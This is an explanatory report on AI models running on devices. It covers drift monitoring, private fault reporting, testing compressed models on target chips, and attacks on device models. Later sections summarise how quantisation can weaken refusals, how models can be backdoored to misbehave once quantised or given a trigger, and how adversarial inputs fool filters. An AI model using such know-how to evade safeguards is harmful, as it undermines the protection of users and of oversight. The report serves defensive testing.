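*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses a model's confidence to detect drift on phones. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and the highest one serves as its confidence. If this is below 0.9, the phone flags the image as possible drift. After each inference, the phone sends the result to the cloud with the time, its location, its identity and the model version. It also uploads 1% of its input images. Single flags are unreliable, so the cloud software looks for something that many of them share, such as snow or a faulty type of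 camera. It then adapts the model to that cause and sends it to the phones. On photographs taken from moving cars, this improved accuracy by an average of 15% over existing methods.

Confidence is only a rough guide, since a model can be confident and wrong. Input statistics can also mislead, because a change in the inputs may be harmless, which Kanneganti and colleagues call "pseudo drift". If a shop near a school starts to attract more pensioners, the average age estimate will rise, but the model may be just as accurate as before. An unchanged model package will normally give the same answer to the same picture, whether or not that answer is correct. Inputs and outputs alone therefore cannot prove that accuracy has fallen, and somebody still has to check a few answers.

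Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on people's incomes, drawing each day's sample from the same population. The Population Stability Index, which sorts values into bands and compares the share in each, gave these results:

| Samples per day | Average days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
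|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

A snack machine with 50 customers a day would be in the first row. Its operator would need to combine data from several days or several machines, and would therefore notice a real change later. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distributions of two samples, did much better at 50 samples, raising a false alarm on an average of 0.4 days. Another method almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced.

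Detectors built for a particular task can do well. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), two detectors reached F1 scores of up to 0.94 for locating wireless devices and 1.00 for finding faulty links (1 is perfect). They learned from labelled data before deployment but needed none afterwards.

Robots are easier to monitor because it is often clear afterwards whether a task succeeded. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses these outcomes to adjust a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail. Each check takes about 2 milliseconds. In simulation, the monitor raised false alarms in 8 to 9% of successful attempts, but in 19 to 37% when several conditions changed at once. In one set of tests, it flagged 94% of failures when its alarm threshold was adjusted using only successful attempts, but 29% when all attempts were used,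 presumably because failures were then included in what counted as normal.

### Counting faults without identifying users

Nazar's reports would give its operator a record of where each phone had been. Makers that only want to know how common a problem is can collect less, for example by using randomised response, in which each device sometimes sends a false answer.

Suppose 10,000 phones each report whether their model has a certain fault. Each phone tells the truth with probability 0.75 and reports the opposite otherwise. Let p be the true share of faulty phones. Those with the fault report yes 75% of the time and those without it report yes 25% of the time, so the expected share of yes reports is

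0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

If 30% of the phones report yes, then 0.30 = 0.25 + 0.5p, so p is 0.10. The maker estimates that 10% of the phones are faulty.

The margin of error follows from the same equation. The standard error of a 30% share among 10,000 reports is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or about 0.0046. Solving for p meant dividing by 0.5, which doubles the standard error to 0.0092. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate is 10%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. This treats the phones as a random sample from a larger group. If they are the entire fleet, the false answers are the only source of uncertainty and the margin is 1.7 points.

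A faulty phone answers yes with probability 0.75, and a sound one with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so seeing a phone's answer can change the odds that it is faulty by a factor of at most 3. If 10% of phones are faulty, a phone that reports yes still has only a 25% chance of being faulty. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results that others see. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so it equals ln 3, or about 1.1.

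Randomising the reports protects privacy but widens the margin. Truthful reports from the same sample would have given a margin of about 0.6 points, and matching that with randomised reports would take more than nine times as many phones. For a fleet of 29 machines like Waterloo's, randomised reports would give a margin of roughly 33 points, which is too wide to be useful. But a vending machine's fault flag describes the machine, not a customer, so its operator can usually collect truthful reports without harming anyone's privacy. Randomised response is better suited to phones, which are numerous and personal.

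Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If a phone makes a fresh random choice every day, ε grows by ln 3 with each report, and after a month its most common answer would almost certainly be the true one. The phone can avoid this by repeating its first answer for as long as the fault status stays the same.

Google has used noise of this kind to find words missing from the dictionary of Gboard, its keyboard app. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* gives the privacy parameter as 10 per device per day, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. That is weak protection against a server that examines individual reports, yet the method still took weeks and often failed for languages with few users. Its replacement found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

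The newer system sends encrypted data to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that the server's operating system cannot read. Before a phone allows decryption, it can check that the enclave is running the published code. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google applies this to Recorder, its phone app for transcribing speech. If a user has opted in, the phone may upload encrypted transcripts. A language model inside the enclave sorts them by topic, and the software adds noise to the totals before Google sees them, giving each user differential privacy with an ε of 1. A model in the enclave could also grade the summaries that phones produce, so developers could estimate their quality without reading anyone's transcripts.

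Enclaves have flaws, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more. Their design adds encryption that lets a server sum the phones' values without reading any individual value. Earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, but this one needs only a single message from each phone. Google plans to use it for SafetyCore, the Android service that helps apps warn people about unwanted content.

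| | Noise added on the phone | Processing in an enclave | Encrypted addition plus an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | An answer that may be false | Encrypted raw data | Encrypted values that the server can read only as a total |
| Main protection | Randomness | Hardware | Encryption, with hardware as a second barrier |
| Google's use | Gboard, with ε of 10 per device per day | Recorder, with ε of 1 per user | SafetyCore, announced in May 2026 |

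Google hopes to learn from aggregate reports how often SafetyCore's warnings are right, but a phone can report whether a warning was right only if it has some evidence, such as the user's reaction. Aggregate reports also cannot help investigate a particular complaint, because the system deliberately hides which phone reported what.

### Language models that people run themselves

A phone maker can update the language model that comes with its phones, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer may never learn who has a copy, cannot suspend an account, and cannot recall the file if it turns out to be dangerous. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that this loss of control makes many standard security measures ineffective.

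How much this matters depends partly on how capable the models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

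Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a newer measurement, covers open-weight models of every size, including those too large for a home computer. It found that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Models that fit on a gaming card cannot be better than the best open-weight models, so their lag in 2026 was probably at least four months. On either estimate, if a cloud provider blocks a dangerous use of its newest model, people may be able to run a similarly capable model without that block within about a year.

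Malicious software on a computer can also use a local model. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) demonstrated this with the model built into Chrome. Network monitoring would not reveal such use.

Outsiders may notice the effects of misuse. OpenAI observes that the groups it investigates combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and the companies that run those services can detect and close the sites and accounts whichever model wrote the text. These companies see only the published content, not the work reports and planning that helped OpenAI understand the influence campaign. Outsiders usually can't see the model itself unless its owner has left the server that runs it open to the internet.

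### The risk of keeping central logs

Provider logs make misuse easier to investigate, but they also put many people's private information in one place. Anthropic's report on misuse describes criminals who broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A store of prompts would attract thieves for the same reason, though the data stolen in that case did not come from AI logs. Governments can also demand access, and Anthropic states that the requests it receives may cover the content of conversations. The company that holds the logs can also later use them for something else. Lagzdin and Ramage give this as a reason for replacing the usual practice of collecting transcripts on a central server and then counting topics.

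This objection is strong against collecting raw prompts, recordings and faces from every device in case they become useful, but much weaker against keeping a short record of what a machine decided. A checkout log of estimated age, threshold and model version contains almost nothing of use to a thief, and a wrongly refused customer could use it to appeal. Adding a face embedding to each entry, as the mall directories did, would turn the log into a store of biometric data.

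Where the law does not require particular logs, operators can keep detailed records on the device for a short time and send out only totals and reports of serious faults. If someone complained before the device deleted the detailed records, an investigator could retrieve them.

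## Is the model on the device the one that was tested?

A device's log can show what its model decided, but not whether that model is the one that was tested. When NIST measures an age-estimation algorithm, the result applies to the version NIST ran. A checkout may run a smaller copy on a different chip, with a different camera. This can happen without tampering, because a maker often has to convert a model to fit it on the device. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026) describes how this affects military and government buyers: developers compress and convert a model after inspectors have reviewed it, so the file that runs in the field differs from the one they reviewed.

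Developers usually train a model with 16 or 32 bits per weight. They may then quantise it, prune it, compile it for a particular chip and add an adapter. Any of these steps can change the model's answers, and so can the images from the device's own camera.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on a short list. For weights between −1 and 1, a common 8-bit scheme stores whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.7312 is stored as 93, because 0.7312 × 127 is 92.86, and the device calculates with 93/127, or 0.7323. A 4-bit version stores whole numbers from −7 to 7. The same weight is stored as 5, because 0.7312 × 7 is 5.12, and the device calculates with 5/7, or 0.7143. The error is 0.0011 with 8 bits and 0.0169 with 4 bits, about 16 times as large.

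One rounding error hardly matters, but a model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Some weights round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel, and the remainder shifts the output slightly.

Some models lose much more accuracy than others when their numerical precision is reduced. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave small language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered the accuracy of LFM2 2.6B by only 1.25 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 3B lost 8.2 points and SmolLM2 1.7B lost 20.

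### Pruning, compilation and adapters

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, to save space and computation. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) measured how this affects the safeguards of small language models. Pruning 20% of the weights of Google's Gemma 2 2B weakened its safety behaviour by no more than 2%, but the safeguards of some other small models failed quickly.

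Compilation translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, and it can fail without warning. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) submitted an 8-bit image-recognition model to Qualcomm's tools for its AI chips. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip's software had discarded the scale values needed to interpret the stored whole numbers. Accuracy was 73.5% when Qualcomm's own tool did the quantisation. A compiler from another chip company, DEEPX, stopped with an error when Shin gave it the same kind of file, which is much safer because nobody can ship a model that does not compile.

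Michelson and colleagues had a similar problem with a 4-bit copy of Gemma 3n. A check showed that its internal calculations produced invalid numbers. A model in that state can still output something that looks like an answer, so without the check they might have dismissed Gemma 3n as weak. After they converted it again from a different 16-bit format, it was the most accurate of the text-generating models they tested.

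If a developer trains an adapter on the 16-bit base model and the device combines the adapter with a 4-bit copy, the copy's weights differ slightly from those used in training. Testing the base and the adapter separately would not reveal a problem with the combination.

### Why small errors change some decisions

Suppose rounding shifts a model's age estimates by up to 0.3 years. A shopper whom the original model put at 31 will still pass a threshold of 25, but one whom it put at 25.1 may now get an estimate of 24.9 and have to wait for an employee. The distance between the original output and the point where the decision changes is called the margin, and rounding matters when it is small.

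Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put this into a formula. They studied reward models, which score two answers and pick the better one, so the margin m is the difference between the scores. If rounding adds a random error to m with a standard deviation of σ, the probability that the decision flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A decision with almost no margin flips about half the time. With a margin of one σ the probability is 16%, and with two it is 2%. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 89 to 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, but it underestimated them for some language models that judge answers in words, so it is not a safe upper limit.

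The number of changed decisions also depends on the test data. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision model, found that 8-bit rounding changed about 0.5% of the model's decisions. Only 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks had a margin below one (on the model's scale), compared with 59% of items in public datasets. A developer who tests only on familiar data could therefore miss most of the changes. Similarly, an age check near a university would probably have more borderline customers than one near a retirement home.

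### Counting changed answers

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two versions of a model, A and B, give different answers:

D = (number of inputs where A and B differ) / n,

where n is the number of inputs. The changed answers fall into three groups. Let L be the number that were right and became wrong, G the number that were wrong and became right, and W the number that changed from one wrong answer to another. Then

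D = (L + G + W) / n, while the change in accuracy = (G − L) / n.

When a modified model corrects some of the original's errors and makes new ones, these changes offset each other in the accuracy figure, but all of them count towards the disagreement rate. Shewale and colleagues compared a reward model with its 4-bit copy on 2,985 pairs of answers. The copy got 60 decisions wrong that the original had got right, and 59 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 decisions (4%) changed. In principle, two versions that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

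D is useful for devices that never receive the correct answers, because calculating it does not require them. A maker can run both versions on unlabelled pictures and count the differences. The result does not show which version is better. Shewale and colleagues stress that a changed decision is not necessarily harmful, particularly where the original model was close to guessing.

### The same file on different chips

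Two devices can give different answers even with identical weights. Michelson and colleagues ran the same 4-bit files with the same prompts on a Mac and a Qualcomm development board. One of the 2,000 questions was too long to run, so it counts as wrong in the accuracy figures and is missing from the last column.

| Model | Accuracy on the Mac | Accuracy on the board | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
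| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 56 of 1,999 (2.8%) |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 224 of 1,999 (11.2%) |

Of LFM2's 224 changed answers, 79 were right only on the Mac, 59 were right only on the board, and 86 were wrong on both. The researchers then repeated 20 of the changed questions per model three times on each machine, and every disagreement reappeared. An investigator handling a complaint may therefore get a different answer from the kiosk's when rerunning the disputed picture on a laptop, even with the right weights file.

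They also used 100 of the questions to test a model that gives a probability for each option. The Mac and the board chose the same option on 97, but on 32 questions at least one probability differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A drone programmed to act only above a certain probability might act with one computer and wait with the other.

The Mac and the board used different software as well as different chips, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Shin's experiment comes closer to finding the cause. Shin ran one image-recognition model on 1,000 pictures on several processors, keeping the file and the scale values the same. The 32-bit version gave identical labels on every pair of processors compared. The 8-bit version gave identical labels on two processors that used the same low-level routines for whole-number arithmetic, but pairs with different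 routines agreed on only 958 to 965 pictures. Shin tested only one unit of each device, but the pattern was consistent. Some cars run a model on two different chips and compare the results as a safety check. With an 8-bit model like this one, the chips could disagree on about 4% of images even when both are working correctly.

*MLVC* (2026), a study of a neural network for video compression, compared a model's numerical outputs rather than its final labels. No two graphics or AI chips produced identical numbers, and some vendors' software deviated slightly even for 32-bit models on ordinary processors. This is compatible with Shin's results because a tiny numerical difference rarely changes which label ranks first. Outputs can also vary between runs on the same chip. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared 87,840 models across makers' AI chips, describes one operation that gave three different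 outputs on AMD hardware over 10,000 runs with the same input.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) is more reassuring. It tested a text classifier on physical phones in 32-bit and 8-bit versions, and no answer changed in any comparison the phones supported. But the test used only 64 texts. If the true disagreement rate were 4.5%, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no changes, so the result does not rule out a rate like Shin's.

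### The device's own camera

Differences between devices' cameras can affect a model's results more than differences between their chips. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and photographed the same pictures with each. One image-recognition model then classified all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, at 59 to 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures it classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly.

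To find the cause, the researchers tested parts of the process separately. Processing the same raw images with two different programs, as a stand-in for two phones' camera software, produced this kind of conflict on 14% of them. Different file compression produced it on 5 to 10%. When five phones classified identical image files, the figure was 0.64%. Those conflicts seemed to come from how the phones decoded JPEG files, and they disappeared when the researchers used another format.

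Ordinary image preparation has a similar effect. In one of Shin's tests, changing how the software resized and cropped pictures changed accuracy by 1.07 points, while quantisation lowered it by 0.12. A maker that checks the compressed weights but lets an installer choose the cropping method leaves the larger source of variation unchecked.

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve deepfake detectors on real smartphone photographs and found that false alarms depended on the phone's image processing and the detector's training data, not on how bright the scene was. A detector could therefore flag a real photograph as fake because of the phone that took it.

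Errors can also be concentrated in one part of a model's range. Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, trained a model to estimate how cloudy water samples are from photographs taken with a Samsung phone. They then photographed 103 of the samples with a Huawei phone. The model was about as accurate as before on fairly clear water, but it underestimated cloudiness more as the samples got cloudier. The Samsung used manual exposure and the Huawei automatic exposure, which may explain part of the difference.

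Training on pictures from many devices can help. *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* (Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader of medical test strips that was trained on photographs from more than 20 phone models to make it more robust. The app also shows an outline that helps users line up the strip, which removes some of the variation before the picture reaches the model. A maker may not need many new pictures for each device. Cidon and colleagues added ten iPhone pictures per category to the training, which reduced conflicts between a Samsung phone and an iPhone to 4.2%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training on Samsung pictures.

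### Refusals in compressed language models

Compression can also change which harmful requests a language model refuses. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed baselines. In ten of the compressed versions, text quality stayed roughly the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score had risen. In the table below, GGUF is a file format widely used on personal computers, while AWQ and GPTQ are quantisation methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

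| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, but refusals fell by at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 2 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to safety. Other models tolerate the same methods well. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ changed Gemma 7B's share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. Another method, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of the model's answers invalid, which any basic test would catch.

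Quantisation can also make a model refuse more requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama 3.2 3B 400 prompts written to get around its safeguards. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it was not simply safer. Kadadekar had found that AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests less often than the original, by 21 to 23 percentage points. The two studies used different prompts and quantisation tools, so they do not contradict each other, but 4-bit versions of the same Llama model can clearly behave differently.

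Kaya also tested 8-bit copies of three models. Their overall compliance rates did not change significantly, but the assessment of whether the model had complied changed for 3 to 10% of prompts. One newly answered harmful request is therefore weak evidence that compression damaged a model's safeguards, and a tester needs to compare rates over hundreds of prompts.

But a stable refusal rate can hide changes in which prompts a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the temporary memory in which a language model keeps its calculations on the text so far. With this memory at 4 bits, Mistral 7B refused 33.4% of 320 harmful prompts, down from 35.6%. The percentages imply that it answered 23 prompts it had refused before and refused 16 it had answered. This kind of compression does not alter the weights file, so its hash would stay the same.

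Standard quality measures can miss bias as well. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models quantized to 3 bits showed bias on 6 to 21% of the test items on which they had previously been unbiased. For the most resilient model, the usual measure of how well it predicts text worsened by less than 11%.

These changes were all accidental, but Kaya also cites research showing that someone can deliberately prepare a model that appears sound at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. An organisation that downloads a model and compresses it therefore needs to test the compressed copy, even if the original passed every test.

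### Testing what the device will run

The most direct check is to test the final model package on the target device. The tester can first run the same saved inputs through the original model and the one on the device, which isolates the effects of compression and the chip. A second test with the real camera covers the rest of the process. Besides accuracy, the results should include how often the two models disagree, which inputs they disagree on, and any large shifts in probability near a threshold.

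Testing on the device also shows whether compression has achieved its purpose. Shin found that the 8-bit model ran about twice as fast as the 32-bit one on two processors but 1.65 to 1.76 times slower on two others, which lacked a suitable instruction. Michelson and colleagues could not get three of their four specialised decision models to work on the board, because of unsupported operations, conversion errors and memory limits.

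Testing the model on the device is difficult because there are so many combinations of model variant, hardware and software. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) benchmarked 26 model variants on four phones and concluded that developers have to measure accuracy on the file each phone's software will run. If every variant worked on every phone, with either of two software engines and on either the main processor or the graphics chip, there would be 416 combinations. LFM2 took about 6.3 seconds per question on the Qualcomm board, so 2,000 questions took around three and a half hours. At that rate, 416 tests would take one device about two months. Using more devices would shorten this, but the tests may have to be repeated for each new version. Companies that supply different variants for different hardware, as Google does with Chrome, have even more to test.

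To reduce the work, Michelson and colleagues suggest using an ordinary computer to eliminate weak models before testing the rest on the board. The same model did better on both machines, but they compared only two models, and its lead was large. Shin's results suggest that devices with the same arithmetic routines could share a test, although only one pair of devices in the study had the same routines. Testers can also concentrate on inputs near the threshold, where they will find changed decisions fastest, but they still need an ordinary sample to estimate how often decisions will change in use. If about 300 randomly chosen inputs produce no disagreements, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

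A fall in accuracy from 75% to 0.5% would be obvious after a few dozen pictures, so a maker can run a short test on every combination to catch the worst failures and keep the long tests for the most common devices and the most consequential decisions. For an age check, that would mean using the camera that the shop will use and focusing more on ages within a few years of 25 than on accuracy across all ages.

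## Who can copy or alter a model on a device they can reach?

Testing the finished model package on a device helps only if nobody changes the package afterwards. The risk depends on who can reach the device and what they can do with it.

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sorts attackers by their access. Some can only choose inputs and see outputs. Others control the device's software, hold the device itself, or have a laboratory that can open its chips. One kind of access does not always bring the others. For example, someone who steals a camera does not automatically control its protected software. The table applies these distinctions to four people who might come into contact with an on-device model.

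| | Copy the weights | Change weights or settings | Mislead the model with inputs | Recover training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App user | Easily, if the app leaves them unprotected | On their own phone | Yes, and can practise without limit | Possible in principle |
| Thief of a device | Often, from its storage | Yes, but the device must return to service to affect anyone else | Can practise on the stolen device | Possible in principle |
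| Technician | Depends on the service access | Yes, perhaps through an ordinary settings menu | Yes | Possible in principle |
| Person in front of the camera | No | No | Yes | Unlikely, because a kiosk reveals so little |

### Copying the weights

Anyone who installs an app also receives the model files inside it, and can unpack the app on a computer to look for them. In their 2021 paper *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues reported that about 40% of Android apps with machine learning did not protect their models. They also extracted models from two thirds of the apps with encrypted models that they analysed. Most of the extracted models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

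In their review *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, 48.81% of them unprotected. Removing duplicates left about 3,000 models, 33.83% of them unprotected. These figures imply that each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average, and each protected one about four times. Some of the widely reused models are probably free public ones that nobody needs to steal, so the share of apps with a trade secret at risk is likely to be lower than 48.81%.

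Apple's own system software is similar. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs and could read the weights in 368 of them (32%). They took most of the files from software images that Apple distributes publicly. The total counts some models more than once because Apple ships identical copies to different kinds of device. Neither this count nor the Android one includes kiosks, whose software is harder for researchers to obtain.

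A copied model file is not always useful. Nayan and colleagues point out that the thief also has to work out what inputs the model expects and what its outputs mean. But if every checkout in a chain runs the same model, a thief who takes one machine home can look for weaknesses in all of them.

An attacker can also imitate a model without seeing its weights, by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on the answers. Nayan and colleagues give 10,000 queries as an example of an economical attack. A script could send that many to a phone app, although this would noticeably drain the battery. At a kiosk, someone would have to present 10,000 faces to the camera.

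### Changing weights and settings

Agyemang and colleagues altered one of Apple's models by overwriting four weights, which take up 16 bytes of its 208-byte weights file. The model chooses whether to group a user's events together or show the most recent ones. After the change, it switched its answer on seven of eight test inputs and was left with a tie on the eighth. The researchers found no check that would have stopped the altered file from running.

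They made this change on a virtual iPhone after removing Apple's restrictions. An ordinary iPhone keeps such models in a sealed part of its storage, which an attacker would have to unseal first. Restarting the test phone restored the original model, although the researchers believe that someone who controlled the start-up process could make the change permanent. The experiment is weak evidence that a stranger could alter a model on an ordinary iPhone, but better evidence that the models depend on a single barrier. The model was also tiny, and *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of AI on phones with the same short title, notes that finding the few weights that matter is much harder in a large network.

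Settings are easier to change than weights because their meaning is usually obvious. The US version of Apple's text-message filter reads its threshold for promotional messages, 0.85, from a separate file. A technician might need only a service password to lower a checkout's age threshold. Encrypting the weights would not prevent this, but a record of who changed each setting would help the retailer discover the change.

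Researchers have demonstrated subtler changes in Android apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, which adds a hidden branch to a finished model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a chosen trigger. The attack worked on 54 of 116 apps. In another experiment, researchers altered the code that resizes or rotates the picture before it reaches the model, rather than the model itself. This attack succeeded in 81.56% of 320 apps. To harm other people with either attack, an attacker would have to persuade them to install the altered app or gain access to their phones.

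There is little public evidence of criminals doing any of this. The tampering cases that Huang and colleagues list are all research demonstrations. Oesch and colleagues describe a real attack on AI cameras, the 2021 breach of the security company Verkada, in which hackers gained access to 150,000 customer cameras. The hackers accessed video and other data, but Oesch and colleagues do not report that anyone changed a model.

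The lack of known tampering cases is only modestly reassuring, because a tampered model's mistakes would look like ordinary errors and many owners never check the model files. But an attacker who controls a camera usually has simpler options than editing its model's weights, such as watching the video or switching the camera off.

### Misleading inputs

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model give the wrong answer. Simple arithmetic shows why a change too small for a person to notice can have a large effect, and why having the weights helps an attacker.

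Suppose a model scores a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0005. Someone who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. The total shift is

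10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

Changing the same pixels at random would typically move the score by about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can still calculate which small changes will have the most effect.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an experiment that measured this advantage on 244 models from real apps. The researchers converted 92.6% of the models into a form that allowed the calculation. Attacks using the weights then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary attacks without them. But keeping the weights secret does not guarantee safety. In a different experiment, researchers who could see only the apps' answers trained substitute models and used them to design attacks, whose success rate averaged 66.6% across ten apps.

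Huang and colleagues consider attacks through inputs less practical on phones, because the phone's owner normally controls what goes into the model and has little reason to deceive it. That reasoning fails for an age check, where the shopper controls the input and may be a 17-year-old trying to buy beer. But a shopper cannot set individual pixels, so any trick has to work despite changes in angle and lighting. The simplest is to hold up a photograph of an older person, which the live-face check in Vilnius is meant to catch.

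The reasoning also fails for phone models that process messages from strangers. Agyemang and colleagues tested the Indian English version of Apple's spam filter on 20 text messages, all of which it labelled correctly. When they inserted invisible characters into the messages, the filter changed its label on 13 of them. The researchers suggest removing such characters before the text reaches the model, but they did not test this remedy.

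### Recovering training data

A model's weights contain traces of the examples it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's data was among those examples, often by looking for unusually confident answers. In a model inversion attack, they try to reconstruct the data. A successful attack on a medical model could reveal that somebody had been a patient.

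There is little evidence that a device thief could do this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found only two papers on attacks against data privacy. In one, a server that coordinated training across many wearable devices could identify whose device a sample came from with up to 92% accuracy. The other reconstructed recognisable pictures from partly processed data that a device sends to a server. Neither experiment started with a finished model on a stolen device. A thief can read stored images, face embeddings and logs directly, so for most kiosks these are a more immediate danger than the weights.

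### Do researchers study the right threats?

Tsiatsikas and colleagues report reviewing 71 papers, but their selection table lists 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The other ten appear to be earlier surveys. Four of the attack papers (24%) and 27 of the defence papers (61%) are about theft, although the abstract gives the second share as half. Six attack papers (35%) are about adversarial inputs, and the reviewers found no defence papers on them.

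Defences may still exist that the search missed. The search for defence papers included terms for trusted execution environments, obfuscation and privacy, but none for robustness or adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist misleading inputs by including them among its training examples. Developers normally do this in a data centre before installing the model, so a paper on the method would have no reason to mention devices, and the search would miss it.

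The review also makes the gap look smaller than it is because it classifies each attack paper by its main technique. Two of the four theft papers go on to use the recovered model to design misleading inputs. If those two were counted by that later use, eight of the 17 attack papers would concern adversarial inputs and two would concern theft alone.

Nayan and colleagues tried published theft methods on models from real apps. Unpacking the apps worked on a large scale, but more elaborate methods mostly failed. The researchers reproduced the published results of one tool that infers a model's structure from its memory traffic, but it failed on the models from real apps. Another tool needed outdated hardware. Attacks that train a substitute model worked on standard research datasets, but the researchers could not load any of their eight suitable real models into the attack tool.

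The defence papers also concentrate on elaborate methods. Three of the review's five categories, containing 28 of the 44 papers, centre on trusted execution environments, while a third of the distinct models in the Android count lacked even encryption. Researchers can clearly measure how well a new way of fitting a model into protected memory works on standard test models, for example by its speed and the share of weights an attacker can recover, which makes it attractive to study even if app developers never adopt it.

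The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to risk. Unprotected models are common, but cheap encryption would protect many of them. Theft mainly harms the maker, who has a commercial reason to pay for protection. An attacker who tricks an age check harms other people and needs only the access every shopper has.

### What the defences cost

Encrypting the model file adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. But the app has to decrypt the model in memory before running it, and someone who controls the phone can search that memory. Earlier researchers also found apps that shipped the decryption key alongside the model.

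Nayan and colleagues tried to recover ten encrypted models from memory but did not obtain a complete one. Some of the apps would not run their models without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country, but a criminal who had the required account or number could still run them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called DeMistify that gets around encryption by making the app's own code run the model for the attacker. It could reuse the models of 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

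Another defence binds a model to one app or device, so that a copy gives wrong answers elsewhere. MMGuard, a tool that Huang and colleagues review, derives a key from the app's signature and builds it into the model's calculations. It also checks the model's hash when the app starts. This added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average, and the tool could protect 37 of 43 apps. An attacker can still alter the app that performs the checks. Binding a model to a device instead uses a secret key in the device's hardware. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers recovered information about the key in one such scheme by studying the locked model and its answers, without reading the key directly.

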